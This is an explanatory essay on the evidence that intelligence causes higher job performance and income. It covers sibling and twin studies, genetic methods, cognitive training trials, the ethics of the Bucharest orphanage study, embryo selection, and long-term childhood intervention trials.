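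The existing figures also rule out some answers, since no average in the dispute is close to zero or 1. Validity varies more between individual jobs than between these averages. Sackett's group estimated an average validity of 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.14, which would put validity above 0.13 in about nine out of ten settings.

### What validity leaves out

With perfect job ratings and a complete record of every applicant, researchers could calculate the validity of an intelligence test exactly, but they still wouldn't know how much better someone would do the job with a higher IQ. The corrections adjust for noisy ratings and a narrow spread of test scores, but not for confounders such as family background.

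Kulikowski argues that the case for intelligence never rested on correlations alone, because there is a good explanation of how it helps. More intelligent people learn what a job requires faster and more thoroughly, and so do it better. On this account, intelligence improves performance through job knowledge. That would change how we read the new ranking of hiring methods from Sackett's group, in which job knowledge tests, with a correlation of 0.40, predict performance better than intelligence tests. Cucina and Hayes calculated that job knowledge and intelligence correlate at about 0.50, so an employer who switches to a knowledge test is still partly selecting for intelligence.

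The explanation is reasonable, but the correlations don't prove it. Good schooling could raise both test scores and job knowledge, which would produce much the same pattern even if intelligence contributed little.

Hiring can also hide the effect of intelligence on job performance. Suppose a firm hires high scorers readily but accepts low scorers only if they seem unusually hard-working. Its low scorers will work harder than its high scorers, and the two groups may perform equally well. A researcher who tested the staff would find a correlation near zero between scores and performance, even if every one of them would do better work with ten more IQ points.

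## Separating intelligence from family, schooling and personality

A researcher who tested that firm's staff could have uncovered the effect of intelligence by also measuring how hard each employee worked, then comparing high and low scorers who worked equally hard. This is called controlling for hard work. A regression, which predicts an outcome from several measurements, can control for many variables at once. The method works if the researcher measures every confounder accurately and doesn't control for any mediator, but both conditions are hard to meet when the outcome is income.

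### What happens when researchers add controls

Suppose one extra standard deviation of intelligence raises earnings by 0.20 of a standard deviation directly, because brighter people do the same job better, and by another 0.15 through schooling, because they stay in education longer and get better-paid jobs. The true total effect is then 0.35. Intelligent people also tend to come from families that can help them into good jobs. Suppose this family help adds 0.10 to the association between intelligence and earnings, although their own intelligence did not produce it.

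*raw association = 0.20 (direct) + 0.15 (through schooling) + 0.10 (family) = 0.45*

| What the researcher controls for | Her estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 |
| Family | 0.35 |
| Schooling | 0.30 |
| Family and schooling | 0.20 |

Controlling for every variable in the data gives an estimate of 0.20, little more than half the true effect. Controlling for schooling alone gives 0.30, if none of the family's help comes through schooling. That estimate is closer to the true effect than the raw figure is, but only because one error partly cancels another.

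Schooling is hard to separate from intelligence because it also affects test scores. *The Effect of Education on Cognitive Ability*, by Falch and Sandgren Massih, studied people who took IQ tests at 10 and again at 20. Among people with similar early scores, each extra year of schooling raised the later score by 2.9 to 3.5 points. Reforms that lengthened schooling provide separate evidence of this effect. Schooling before the test can therefore be a confounder, while schooling after it is a mediator. Studies usually control for total years of education, which combines the two.

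Controlling for schooling also creates the same problem as the firm's hiring policy. Murray (1998) points out in *Income Inequality and IQ* that a person of average IQ who finishes college probably has other qualities that help at work, which a very bright person who doesn't finish may lack. A comparison among graduates therefore compares bright people with unusually determined ones, which can hide part of even the direct effect of intelligence.

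Murray, who co-wrote the controversial book *The Bell Curve*, used a large American survey that had tested people in 1980 and then followed their careers. After controlling for an index of parents' income, education and occupation, he found that each extra IQ point was associated with $462 more in earnings in 1993 among 8,098 people. The standardised coefficient was 0.31 for IQ and 0.10 for the parents' index.

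But two families with the same index can differ in how much they read to their children or whom they know, so the $462 may include other advantages of a good home. The estimate could also be too low. Parents' income partly reflects their own intelligence, which their children partly inherit. If the test measures a child's intelligence imperfectly, some of the effect of that intelligence will appear in the regression as an effect of the parents' income.

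Adding more measures of family background doesn't settle how much it matters. Murray describes how Sanders Korenman and Christopher Winship added many more to the same data and concluded that family background mattered much more than *The Bell Curve* had claimed. He objected that many of these measures partly reflect traits that parents pass on genetically.

### Comparing brothers and sisters

Siblings offer a way round this argument. Instead of trying to measure a family, a researcher can subtract one sibling from the other:

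*difference in earnings = effect per IQ point × difference in IQ + other differences between the siblings*

Anything the two share, such as their parents' wealth or the street they grew up on, drops out even if nobody recorded it.

Murray found 2,859 pairs of full siblings in the survey who had lived with both parents at least until the younger was seven. Within these pairs, each extra IQ point was associated with $453 more in yearly earnings. When he treated the same people as unrelated and controlled for the parents' index instead, the figure was $446. He also compared pairs in which one sibling had an IQ between about 90 and 109 and the other scored 120 or more. The higher scorers earned a median of $11,500 a year more than their siblings, whose median earnings were $22,000. In 228 pairs, only one sibling had a college degree, and in 88 percent of those it was the higher scorer.

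Because the Danish draft board tests nearly all young men, Hegelund, Flensborg-Madsen and colleagues (2019) could compare brothers on a much larger scale in *The influence of familial factors*. The supplement, *List of ICD Codes*, gives results for the income of 228,817 men at age 30. Each additional IQ point was associated with a rise of 0.003 in the logarithm of income, or about 0.3 percent, both among the men as a whole and among brothers. A man near the average IQ would therefore earn 4 to 5 percent more with 15 more points. The gain per point was smaller at higher IQs.

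Family background made more difference to other outcomes. Among Danish brothers, IQ's association with school marks was about a quarter weaker than among the men as a whole, and its association with claiming social benefits was about half as strong. Korenman and Winship found that comparing siblings, instead of controlling for the parents' index, reduced the link between IQ and years of schooling by about a quarter but the link with wages by only 4 percent.

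In *More than General Intelligence*, Edwards and DeYoung (2026) reanalyzed the American survey with decades more income data. At first, *g* seemed to matter about twice as much between families as within them. But families differ more from one another in *g* than siblings do, so the gap could have come from that wider spread rather than a larger effect. When they used a measure with a fixed unit, most of the gap disappeared, except for education and occupational status. The coefficient for occupational status was 0.53 between families and 0.40 within them.

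These results make it unlikely that rich parents explain most of the link between IQ and income. But siblings differ in many ways besides intelligence. One may have had a serious illness that lowered both his test score and his later earnings. Parents may also favour one child, or spend more on the one who seems cleverer. And full siblings share only about half of the genes that vary between people, so one may inherit better health as well as higher intelligence. When the Danish researchers adjusted for birth complications, childhood psychiatric and neurological diagnoses, and some measures of family background, the figure among brothers fell from 0.003 to 0.002.

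Sibling comparisons also can't meet George's demand for proof that IQ matters more than family or country of birth, because siblings usually share both. Murray stressed that family could still have a large effect on earnings.

### Comparing identical twins

Identical twins share a home and almost all their genes, so comparing them removes more confounders. *The co-twin methodology and returns to schooling* (Sandewall, Cesarini and Johannesson, 2014) studied 890 pairs of Swedish men who had taken the military's intelligence test at about 18. It compared their scores with their taxable incomes in 2005, leaving out anyone who earned too little to have been working full time.

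In a study of twins, an extra standard deviation of IQ (15 points) went with about 16 percent more income when the twins were treated as unrelated individuals. Within pairs, a twin who scored a standard deviation higher earned 7.4 percent more than a co-twin with the same schooling. The gap between the two figures therefore reflects schooling as well as family and genes. The study's other figures imply that a twin with an extra standard deviation of IQ had about half a year more schooling. Adding the income that went with that extra schooling raises the within-pair figure to about 9 percent.

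Even 9 percent may be too low, because comparing twins magnifies errors in the test. Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.90, so a tenth of the variance in scores is error. Subtracting one twin's score from the other's removes most of the real variation, because twins are so alike, but it removes none of the error. If *c* is the correlation between the scores of the two members of a pair, then:

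*reliability of the difference = (0.90 − c) / (1 − c)*

Siblings' scores correlate at about 0.50, so the reliability of the difference between their scores is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80. For identical twins with a correlation of 0.85, it is 0.05 / 0.15, or 0.33, so two-thirds of the variance in their score differences is noise. The table shows what would happen if one standard deviation of intelligence raised income by 10 percent in every comparison and there were no confounding.

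| People compared | Correlation of their scores | Reliability of the difference | Gain the researcher would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated people | 0 | 0.90 | 9 percent |
| Siblings | 0.50 | 0.80 | 8 percent |
| Identical twins | 0.85 | 0.33 | 3.3 percent |

A researcher who didn't know about the effect of test error might conclude that genes explain most of the association, when test error causes the whole drop from 9 percent to 3.3 percent. Test error may also account for some of the smaller drops in the sibling studies.

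In the Swedish sample, the twins' scores correlated at 0.82, so a test with a reliability of 0.90 would measure differences between twins with a reliability of 0.44. Correcting the 9 percent for this raises it to about 20 percent, slightly more than the corrected figure of 18 percent for the same men treated as individuals. On these numbers, there is no sign of confounding. But the correction is very sensitive to the test's reliability, which the researchers assumed rather than measured. If it were 0.95, the corrected twin figure would be 12 percent, and if it were 0.85, it would be over 50 percent. There is also sampling error, with a 95 percent confidence interval around the original 7.4 percent that runs from about 2 to 13 percent.

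Economists had estimated the value of a year's education by comparing identical twins, assuming that both were equally able. Sandewall's group found that the twin with more schooling also tended to have the higher IQ, and that adjusting for this reduced the estimated value of schooling by about 15 percent.

The same criticism applies to twin studies of intelligence, because something must have made one twin score higher than the other. Earlier research had found that the twin who is heavier at birth tends to do better in intelligence, education and earnings. If conditions in the womb also affect health or strength, those differences may explain part of the 9 percent. Differences in schooling before the test could also have caused the difference in scores, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only the pairs in which both twins had completed three years of high school. With schooling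 held fixed, the effect of IQ was larger in that group, at about 13 percent.

### Using genes as a coin toss

Researchers can also use twins to estimate how far the same genes influence both intelligence and success. A German study, reported by The Debrief, compared identical twins with fraternal twins, who are no more alike genetically than other siblings. The study attributed between 69 and 98 percent of the association between IQ at about 23 and social status four years later to genes. This is evidence that a shared home does not produce most of the association. But the percentage would be the same whether genes raise status by raising intelligence or affect the two separately, for instance by making some people healthier.

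Mendelian randomisation tries to separate these possibilities. Each parent has two copies of most genes and passes on one of them at random, so conception resembles the coin toss in the ideal experiment. Researchers find genetic variants that go with higher intelligence, and then check whether people who have more of them also earn more. The effect of intelligence is the ratio of the two results:

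*effect of intelligence on income = effect of the variants on income / effect of the variants on intelligence*

If a set of genetic variants adds 2 IQ points and 2 percent to income, each point raises income by 1 percent. The variants serve as an instrument, something that shifts intelligence but isn't tied to the confounders.

But the toss is random only among children of the same parents. A child with many of these variants probably has parents with many of them too, and those parents may have been richer and better educated, which makes their genes a confounder. If the parents' help adds another 1 percent to the child's income, the researcher sees a gain of 3 percent for 2 points and concludes that each point is worth 1.5 percent. Marriage between people of similar education makes the confounding worse, because it concentrates the variants in the same families as other advantages.

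Researchers can address this problem by comparing siblings, or by measuring the parents' genes and controlling for them. If one brother has more of the variants than another, he got them by luck. Large collections of DNA from siblings have made this practical since about 2022, and have changed how researchers read older results. Polygenic scores predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many variants. In *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, Lin, Procopio and colleagues found that about half of the scores' power to predict cognitive and educational outcomes came from differences between families. Scores for height and body mass index lost less of their power among siblings. A genetic study of unrelated people could therefore greatly overstate the effects of intelligence, even though nobody chooses their genes.

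Within-family studies, like twin studies, give less precise estimates than studies of unrelated people. A score that predicts only half as well needs a much larger sample. Much of the early work was also about schooling and health rather than the effect of intelligence on income. Comparing siblings doesn't guarantee that the variants affect income only through intelligence, which is the exclusion condition. If some of the same variants make people more patient, the ratio includes the value of patience in the value of intelligence. Researchers can check whether different sets of variants give the same estimate, but they don't know everything that each variant does.

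### Personality and effort

Patience and similar traits are a problem for every design discussed so far, because they differ even between twins. Sweden has unusually good data on these traits because each conscript had an interview with a psychologist as well as taking the intelligence test. *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability* (Lindqvist and Vestman, 2011) found that unemployed and poorly paid men had scored low in the interview rather than on the test. Intelligence was the better predictor of skilled workers' wages and of earnings above the median.

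*The Rising Return to Noncognitive Skill* (Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2022) reports that the extra pay that went with teamwork and leadership skills roughly doubled in Sweden between 1992 and 2013. The extra pay for cognitive skill was fairly stable, falling slightly in the 2000s. Among men with similar education, teamwork and leadership skills now bring more extra pay than cognitive skill does. However, if intelligence raises pay through schooling more than leadership does, comparing men with similar education understates the relative value of intelligence.

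Whether to control for personality depends on where it comes from. A boy's confidence is a mediator if it comes from always having found schoolwork easy, but it may be a confounder if he gets it from his mother. An interviewer can't tell which is the case, and may also rate a man's leadership more highly because he talks intelligently. Physical traits raise similar problems. In *Height and Earnings*, Lundborg, Nystedt and Rooth (2014) found from the records of 450,000 Swedish conscripts that cognitive and noncognitive skills, family background and muscular strength all help explain why tall men earn more.

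Effort can also affect the test score itself. Someone who works through a long, dull survey test with nothing at stake may be just as diligent at work, so their score predicts their income partly because it measures diligence. Other lapses of effort, such as those caused by a bad night's sleep, would instead make scores noisier and weaken their association with income.

One test in the American surveys asks people to use a key to translate numbers into letters as fast as possible, which takes more effort than reasoning. Edwards and DeYoung found that in the older survey, speed on such tests predicted income independently of *g*, with coefficients of 0.20 for speed and 0.34 for *g*. Diligence is one possible explanation. But in a survey of the next generation, which used a computerised version of the tests, the coefficients were 0.01 for speed and 0.28 for *g*.

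A better check would be to pay a random half of the test-takers for correct answers and then follow everyone's earnings. If scores were less strongly associated with earnings in the paid half than in the unpaid half, diligence on the test would explain part of the usual association. If they were more strongly associated, poor effort would mostly have been adding noise. This experiment would be cheaper and safer than one that tried to change intelligence.

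### How much income is left to explain

These are the gains that go with 15 extra IQ points in the family-based studies:

| Comparison | Gain in income |
|---|---|
| Danish brothers at age 30 | 3 to 5 percent |
| Swedish identical twins, schooling held fixed | 7 percent |
| Swedish identical twins, including the gain through schooling | 9 percent |
| The same, corrected for noise in the test | 12 to 20 percent, possibly more |
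| American siblings aged 28 to 36 | 29 percent |

The American figure is $453 times 15, divided by the average earnings of the siblings with middling IQs. It includes people who were out of work for part of the year, which widens the gaps, whereas the Swedish study left out men with very low incomes. Incomes are also more unequal in the United States. Sandewall's group cites a review of 24 American studies in which a standard deviation of IQ went with a gain of about 27 percent, compared with 16 percent in their own sample before they made comparisons within pairs.

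Age probably explains some of the low Danish figure. Edwards and DeYoung found that *g* had very little effect on income before 25, and the association was negative among people aged 21 and 22 in the younger survey. Many bright people that age are still studying or have just started work. At 30, some Danish graduates would have been only a few years into their careers.

Comparing siblings hardly changed the figure for income within either the Danish or the American data. The country, the age and the choice of whom to count may therefore affect the figure more than family does.

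George originally claimed that intelligence correlates with money without causing it. For that to be true, something other than intelligence would have to raise both the test scores and the incomes of the higher-scoring siblings in all three countries, and explain the whole income gap between siblings. Health and diligence could explain some of it. The evidence is compatible with a true effect of 3 percent in Denmark and with one of 20 percent in the United States.

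## Why intelligence cannot be assigned in an experiment

Assigning intelligence at random would rule out health and diligence as explanations for a difference in income, but researchers cannot do this. No known treatment raises general intelligence much without changing anything else about a person. Outcomes such as earnings and influence take decades to appear. Research ethics also forbids some of the most informative experiments, even when an effective treatment exists.

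### Training and drugs

Brain training would be the easiest treatment to give. People practise a demanding mental task for a few weeks, such as remembering which letter appeared three places back in a sequence, hoping to get better at thinking in general. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes a meta-analysis of 87 studies that trained working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and work with it. People who trained scored about 0.8 of a standard deviation higher than a comparison group on the tasks they had practised or close copies of them. Their advantage was about 0.3 on other memory tasks, and less than 0.1 (1.5 IQ points) on tests of reading, arithmetic, and verbal and nonverbal ability.

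Other kinds of training do no better. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, combined 14 meta-analyses of memory training, video games, music and chess, with 21,968 participants in total. The average gain on abilities unlike the practised ones was 0.12 standard deviations, just under 2 IQ points. But many of the studies compared trainees with people who did nothing and so had no reason to expect to improve, and journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones. When Gobet and Sala kept only the studies whose comparison group did another activity, and corrected for unpublished results, the average gain was 0.00.

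The best evidence that an experiment can raise intelligence comes from a German trial. *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children’s Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills* (Berger, Fehr and colleagues, 2024) reports on 31 first-grade classes in Mainz, 15 of which were randomly chosen to spend one lesson a day on memory training for five weeks. The other classes had their usual lessons. Right after the training, the 279 trained children outperformed the other 293 only on memory tasks. A year later, they were 0.24 to 0.38 standard deviations ahead in geometry, on a standard reasoning test and in resisting impulses. Three years after the training, they were 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school.

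If the benefits of training take a year to develop, most earlier studies ended too soon to detect them. But this is one trial, and the researchers found out where only 393 of the 572 children went to secondary school. The training also improved self-control, which helps at school whether or not a child reasons better. So even if the result is correct, we can't tell from it how much reasoning contributed.

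Stimulant drugs act within hours, so researchers can test them cheaply. In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) combined trials in which people who were not short of sleep took a drug or a placebo and then did mental tests. Methylphenidate, which doctors prescribe for attention disorders, raised performance by about 0.21 of a standard deviation. Modafinil, a drug for excessive sleepiness, raised it by 0.12, and d-amphetamine had no clear effect. In *Prescription Stimulants’ Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory*, Ilieva, Hook and Farah reviewed 48 studies with 1,409 participants and also judged the benefits modest. The tests in these studies mostly measured memory and attention, and the effect wears off with the drug.

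Stimulants also change more than thinking. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* tested a range of doses and found no improvement on any mental test, but the participants felt better. If an employer gave such a drug to half the staff and they got more done, the employer couldn't tell whether they had become cleverer or just more cheerful. In another trial, Andreas Franke and colleagues gave stimulants to 39 chess players, who then thought longer about their moves and lost more games by running out of time.

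### What research ethics forbids

Lead in the blood, too little iodine before birth and severe neglect in infancy all lower intelligence, some of them by ten IQ points or more. An unethical experimenter could poison a random half of a city's children with lead and compare their incomes with the other half's forty years later. This would assign a large loss of intelligence at random, but lead does other damage that could also affect income.

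Lowering people's intelligence for an experiment would break the most basic rule of research ethics, which is that researchers may not deliberately harm people to learn something. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, also requires that participants consent freely and know what they are agreeing to. Young children can't give this kind of consent, so their parents or guardians decide for them. To protect the children, American regulations generally allow research on them only if the risk is no greater than in ordinary life or if they stand to benefit directly.

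Before a trial starts, experts should be uncertain whether the treatment group or the comparison group will do better, a condition known as equipoise. Otherwise the researchers would be giving half the participants something they believed to be worse. Researchers also shouldn't withhold a treatment they know works. If one group is clearly doing better halfway through a medical trial, an independent board can stop it and offer everyone the better treatment.

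These rules make it hard to wait for long-term results, because the better a treatment works, the less time researchers can justify withholding it from the control group. Suppose a safe treatment added ten IQ points, and by the age of seven the treated children were obviously thriving. A board would stop the trial and give the treatment to the control group, and nobody would learn what the ten points were worth at age 40.

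### The Bucharest orphanages

Defenders of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project say it came close to breaking these rules, and critics say it broke them. Romania's communist government had left about 170,000 children in institutions, where a few staff looked after many infants and rarely played with or comforted them. In 2001 three American researchers, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah, began a trial of foster care for children in six of these institutions. They screened 187 children under about two and a half, excluded 51 for medical reasons, and assigned the other 136 at random by drawing numbered slips of paper from a hat. Half went to foster families whom the project had recruited and paid, and half stayed where they were.

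At 18, the foster care group had an average IQ of 73.5 and the other group 64.7. Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, put the difference at 9 points. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 1 to 17, because only 95 of the 136 took the test. Local children who had never lived in an institution had an average IQ of 95, so foster care closed less than a third of the gap.

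The 9 points probably understate the benefit of leaving an institution early. The Romanian authorities gradually found families for most of the comparison group, and only 20 of those 68 children were still in institutions at four and a half. The researchers still counted every child in the group assigned by the draw. Moving the children who left into the other group would have lost the benefit of randomisation, since the authorities may have found homes first for the healthiest or most appealing children.

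This is a large and lasting change in IQ, and the draw rules out confounding. But foster care changed much besides intelligence. The fostered children also grew better and had fewer emotional problems, and Humphreys and colleagues calculated that the security of their attachment to a caregiver accounted for 71 percent of the effect on IQ. If they earn more at 40, it could be because they trust people more easily. An average IQ of 74 is also far below the range in which most people would like to know what more intelligence is worth, especially for machines.

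In The Hastings Center's *Romanian Orphans Study*, the investigators defended the trial by saying that Romania's secretary of state for child protection had invited them. Many officials believed that institutions were better than foster families, which they associated with trafficking, and the investigators cited this disagreement as evidence of equipoise. They also argued that they kept no child in an institution and that all 136 would have stayed there without the project. According to *Timing of Intervention Affects Brain Electrical Activity in Children*, they sought consent from the city's six child protection commissions and, where possible, the biological parents. They also agreed with the government that no fostered child would return to an institution and that the foster families would continue to receive support after the trial.

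Joseph Fins, a physician and medical ethicist, had objected in The Hastings Center's *Romanian Orphans* that the uncertainty was not genuine. He argued that the institutions were obviously harming children, even if nobody could be sure how far foster children would recover, and that researchers who saw this had a duty to rescue them. Parents who had lived under a dictatorship, he added, were in no position to refuse powerful officials and foreign scientists. He thought the researchers should have placed every child in foster care and then compared those who had left the institutions at different ages.

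Placing all the children in foster care would have given a weaker answer. Within the foster care group, each month's delay in leaving the institution was associated with an IQ about 0.8 points lower at age 18, a result at the usual threshold of statistical significance. Doubling the number of foster children would have made this estimate more precise. But with no children left in institutions for comparison, the researchers could not have measured how much foster care helped overall, which was what Romanian officials had asked.

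In a second essay, The Hastings Center's *Romanian Orphans Study*, the ethicist Joseph Millum replied to Fins that being harmed by an institution is different from being harmed by research. The researchers had not put anyone in an institution, their tests did no damage, and they could not have spent a research grant entirely on foster homes. An earlier critic, Douglas Wassenaar, had made the more practical objection that the researchers had no plan to move the comparison group into foster care if foster care proved better. Fins took up this objection in The Hastings Center's *Orphans to History*. The researchers replied that only 12 of those children were still in institutions by then, but admitted to second thoughts about not having tried to improve the institutions.

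Fins also doubted that the trial had led Romania to ban the institutionalisation of children under two, because the ban came in 2004 and the main results in 2007. But the trial could still have influenced the ban, since the researchers had briefed officials as the results came in. Either way, nobody could now repeat the trial in Romania. It was possible only because institutional care was normal there and experts still disagreed about the alternative, a disagreement the trial's results have helped to end.

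### Choosing and editing embryos

Parents can already pay for something that resembles a treatment for intelligence. Fertility clinics often create several embryos and transfer one. A company can read each embryo's DNA from a few cells and calculate polygenic scores to predict intelligence and other traits. In 2025 the American company Nucleus Genomics launched such a service for $5,999, which Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* dismissed as marketing that went far beyond the science. The company now says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and offer predictions about height, eye colour and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026). *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) accuses Herasight, a competitor, and similar firms of pressuring parents to give their children a head start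 before birth.

The expected gain is the product of three numbers:

*gain = how far the best embryo stands out × spread of scores among the embryos × IQ points per unit of score*

The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean of the ten. Embryos with the same parents vary only about 0.71 times as much as unrelated people. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports a score that explains 16.4 percent of the variance in a reasoning test, equivalent to 6.1 IQ points for each standard deviation of the score. About 88 percent of this seems to remain when researchers compare siblings, leaving 5.4 points. The gain over an average embryo is then 1.54 × 0.71 × 5.4, or about 6 points. Correcting for the reasoning test being short would raise the gain to about 7 points. With three embryos to choose from, which is more typical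 of older patients, the gain falls to about 3.

The advertised figures can look larger. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported in November 2026 that Nucleus projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest embryos, the gain over an average embryo is half that, about 7 points, which agrees with the calculation above. An older analysis, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, estimated that selecting among ten embryos with this kind of genetic data could gain at most 9 points.

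Critics think the real gain could be much smaller. In a UC Davis magazine article, Emily Merchant points out that the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15 percent of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 percent among siblings, and almost none among people of colour. Scores for intelligence seem to lose less of their predictive power among siblings than scores for education do. But the evidence for the score used in the calculation comes from developers who sell it and have not fully disclosed how they built it. The first children selected this way are still too young to show whether the predictions were right.

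Comparing these children with others won't reveal what the extra points are worth. Their parents could afford fertility treatment and a genetic test, and presumably care a great deal about achievement, so the children would probably have done well anyway. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) observes that some families are already buying a potential genetic advantage that others can't buy. Even among buyers, the choice is about more than intelligence. *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly, covers why most parents don't just pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. A couple who reject an embryo because of its risk of diabetes are also changing their child's future health.

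In a randomized trial, couples with several healthy embryos could agree to let a coin decide whether the clinic transfers the one with the highest intelligence score or one picked at random. If ten IQ points raise income by a fifth of a standard deviation, a six-point gain from selection would raise it by 0.12 standard deviations. The trial would need about 1,100 births in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect. Many parents who had paid for a score would refuse to ignore it, but a large group of clinics could run a trial of this size. Measuring the effect on mid-career income would take decades, since children conceived at the start of 2027 would not turn 40 until 2067.

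Even if researchers could assign intelligence in an experiment, the result would still be ambiguous, because part of any gain in income could come from better health. Among siblings, those with higher intelligence scores also tend to have less heart disease and diabetes.

Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA, so it could in principle do more than embryo selection, which is limited to the variants the parents have. In 2025 several American start-ups, including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans for research on editing embryos to prevent disease. Intelligence would be a much harder target. Thousands of variants influence it, most by a small fraction of an IQ point, so an editor would have to make a great many changes without a damaging mistake. Polygenic scores also rely on markers that may only sit near the variants that affect intelligence. Such markers are good enough for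 prediction, but editing them would achieve nothing. Editing also raises more serious ethical concerns than selection, since a mistake would pass to the child's descendants. Many countries forbid pregnancies with edited embryos, and China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui after he announced the first edited babies in 2018.

### Trials that have already lasted decades

For three trials, the wait is already over because they began between the 1960s and the 1980s. Each gave something to poor children and later recorded their adult earnings.

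| Trial | Lasting difference in test scores | Difference in earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Guatemala, nutrition | About 4 IQ points | Men's hourly wages 46 percent higher, no clear effect for women |
| Jamaica, stimulation | About 6 IQ points at 22 | 25 percent higher at 22, 37 percent at 31 |
| Perry Preschool, United States | None by the age of 10 | Median 36 percent higher at 40 |

In 1969, researchers in Guatemala randomly chose two of four villages to receive atole, a gruel rich in protein and calories, and offered the other two a sweet drink with no protein. Medical care was free in all four. The study included 2,392 children and ended in 1977. John Hoddinott and colleagues (2008) analysed the wages of 1,424 of them and found higher wages among men who had received the gruel before the age of three. A related analysis by John Maluccio and colleagues (2009) found gains of about a quarter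 of a standard deviation in reading and nonverbal reasoning for both women and men.

The women's results make it hard to credit the men's higher wages to intelligence. The women's test scores rose about as much as the men's, and they completed an extra 1.2 grades of school, but their wages didn't clearly rise. Perhaps the women had few jobs in which reasoning paid. Or the men may have earned more because better-fed boys grow into bigger and stronger men, and many of these men did manual work. The trial can't separate these explanations. It also randomised only four villages, so a new road or factory near one of them could distort the result, although comparing children of different ages within each village reduces that risk.

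The Jamaican trial focused on play rather than food, and it randomised individual children. In 1986 and 1987, Sally Grantham-McGregor and her colleagues enrolled 129 children in Kingston, aged 9 to 24 months, who were unusually short for their age, a sign of poor nutrition. For two years, health workers visited about half the children for an hour a week, brought homemade toys, and showed their mothers how to play and talk with them. Some children in each group also received a milk-based supplement, but its early benefits didn't last.

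At 22, the children who had received visits scored 6.3 IQ points higher than the others. Paul Gertler and colleagues (2014) found 105 of the original 129 and estimated that the visits had raised earnings by a quarter. This is the best evidence that intelligence raises earnings, because the IQ gain lasted and higher earnings followed. But the visited children were also less depressed, got into fewer fights and stayed in education longer. The extra schooling may be one way the higher IQ raised earnings, but a calmer temperament is a separate reason to earn more.

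Perry Preschool, in Ypsilanti, Michigan, shows why crediting all the benefits to IQ would be misleading. Between 1962 and 1967, researchers enrolled 123 Black three- and four-year-olds from poor families, with IQs between about 70 and 85. They assigned 58 to the preschool and 65 to a comparison group, largely at random, although they moved a few children whose mothers worked and couldn't take part in the home visits. Children usually attended for two years, with two and a half hours of preschool each weekday and a weekly home visit.

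The IQs of the children who attended preschool rose at first. At five, they averaged about 95, compared with about 84 for the children who did not attend. By the age of 10, both groups averaged 85. Yet the preschool group later did better in many ways. By 40, 36 percent of them had five or more arrests, compared with 55 percent of the others. Their median yearly earnings were $20,800, compared with $15,300.

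If researchers had measured only IQ at five and earnings at 40, dividing the 36 percent rise in earnings by 11 points would have given a value of more than 3 percent per IQ point. That is higher than in any of the family comparisons except the most generous reading of the Swedish twin data. But the figure would have included the effects of everything else the preschool changed. James Heckman, Rodrigo Pinto and Peter Savelyev (2013) traced a large part of the later benefits to better behaviour, especially less aggression and rule-breaking.

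Intelligence could still have played a part at Perry. A six-year-old who starts school with a temporary lead may get more encouragement from teachers, and that encouragement may continue after the lead is gone. IQ tests may also have missed a lasting mental benefit. Humphreys and colleagues mention that the preschool group did better at age 54 on tests of executive functioning, which covers planning, holding things in mind and controlling impulses. IQ gains also don't always fade. The Abecedarian Project in North Carolina gave infants from high-risk families several years of intensive early education, and the children's IQ scores were still higher at age 21.

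A rough comparison suggests that something besides IQ also raised earnings in the other two trials. Among the American siblings, each extra IQ point was associated with about 2 percent higher earnings. At that rate, the Jamaican gain of 6 points would raise earnings by 12 percent and the Guatemalan gain of 4 points by 8 percent, far less than the trials found. Part of the gap may arise because an extra point raises earnings more for a malnourished child than for an average American, or because small trials often exaggerate effects. But toys, gruel and preschool all fail the exclusion condition, because each changed more than intelligence.

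## Natural experiments with nutrition, pollution and recruitment

The trials in Jamaica, Guatemala and Michigan enrolled between about a hundred and a few thousand children. Governments and companies have changed the food, air and schooling of millions of people, usually for reasons unrelated to research. Economists can treat such a change as a natural experiment if it affected some people but not others like them.

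### Dividing one effect by another

Researchers look for an event that raised or lowered cognitive ability in one group but not in a comparable one. They then divide the event's effect on the group's earnings by its effect on the group's test scores, as geneticists do with the effects of DNA variants.

If a programme raised IQ by 4 points and earnings by 8 percent, the estimate is 2 percent a point. But suppose the programme also made people healthier, and half of the gain in earnings came from their better health. Then only 4 percent came through intelligence, and a point is really worth 1 percent. The programme has failed the exclusion condition, and the ratio contains an error:

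*ratio = true value of a point + (earnings gained by other routes / IQ points gained)*

An event's other benefits inflate the estimate more when the event changes intelligence less. In the example, the ratio is 1 + 4/4, or 2 percent. If the programme had raised IQ by 1 point and done just as much for health, the ratio would be 1 + 4/1, or 5 percent.

### Iodine in American salt

An unborn child needs iodine to make the thyroid hormones that guide brain growth. In the early twentieth century, many Americans got too little iodine because their local soil and water contained little of it. In 1924 the Morton Salt Company began selling iodised salt across the country. Children born soon afterwards in low-iodine areas had an advantage over those born there a few years earlier, while children in iodine-rich areas gained little.

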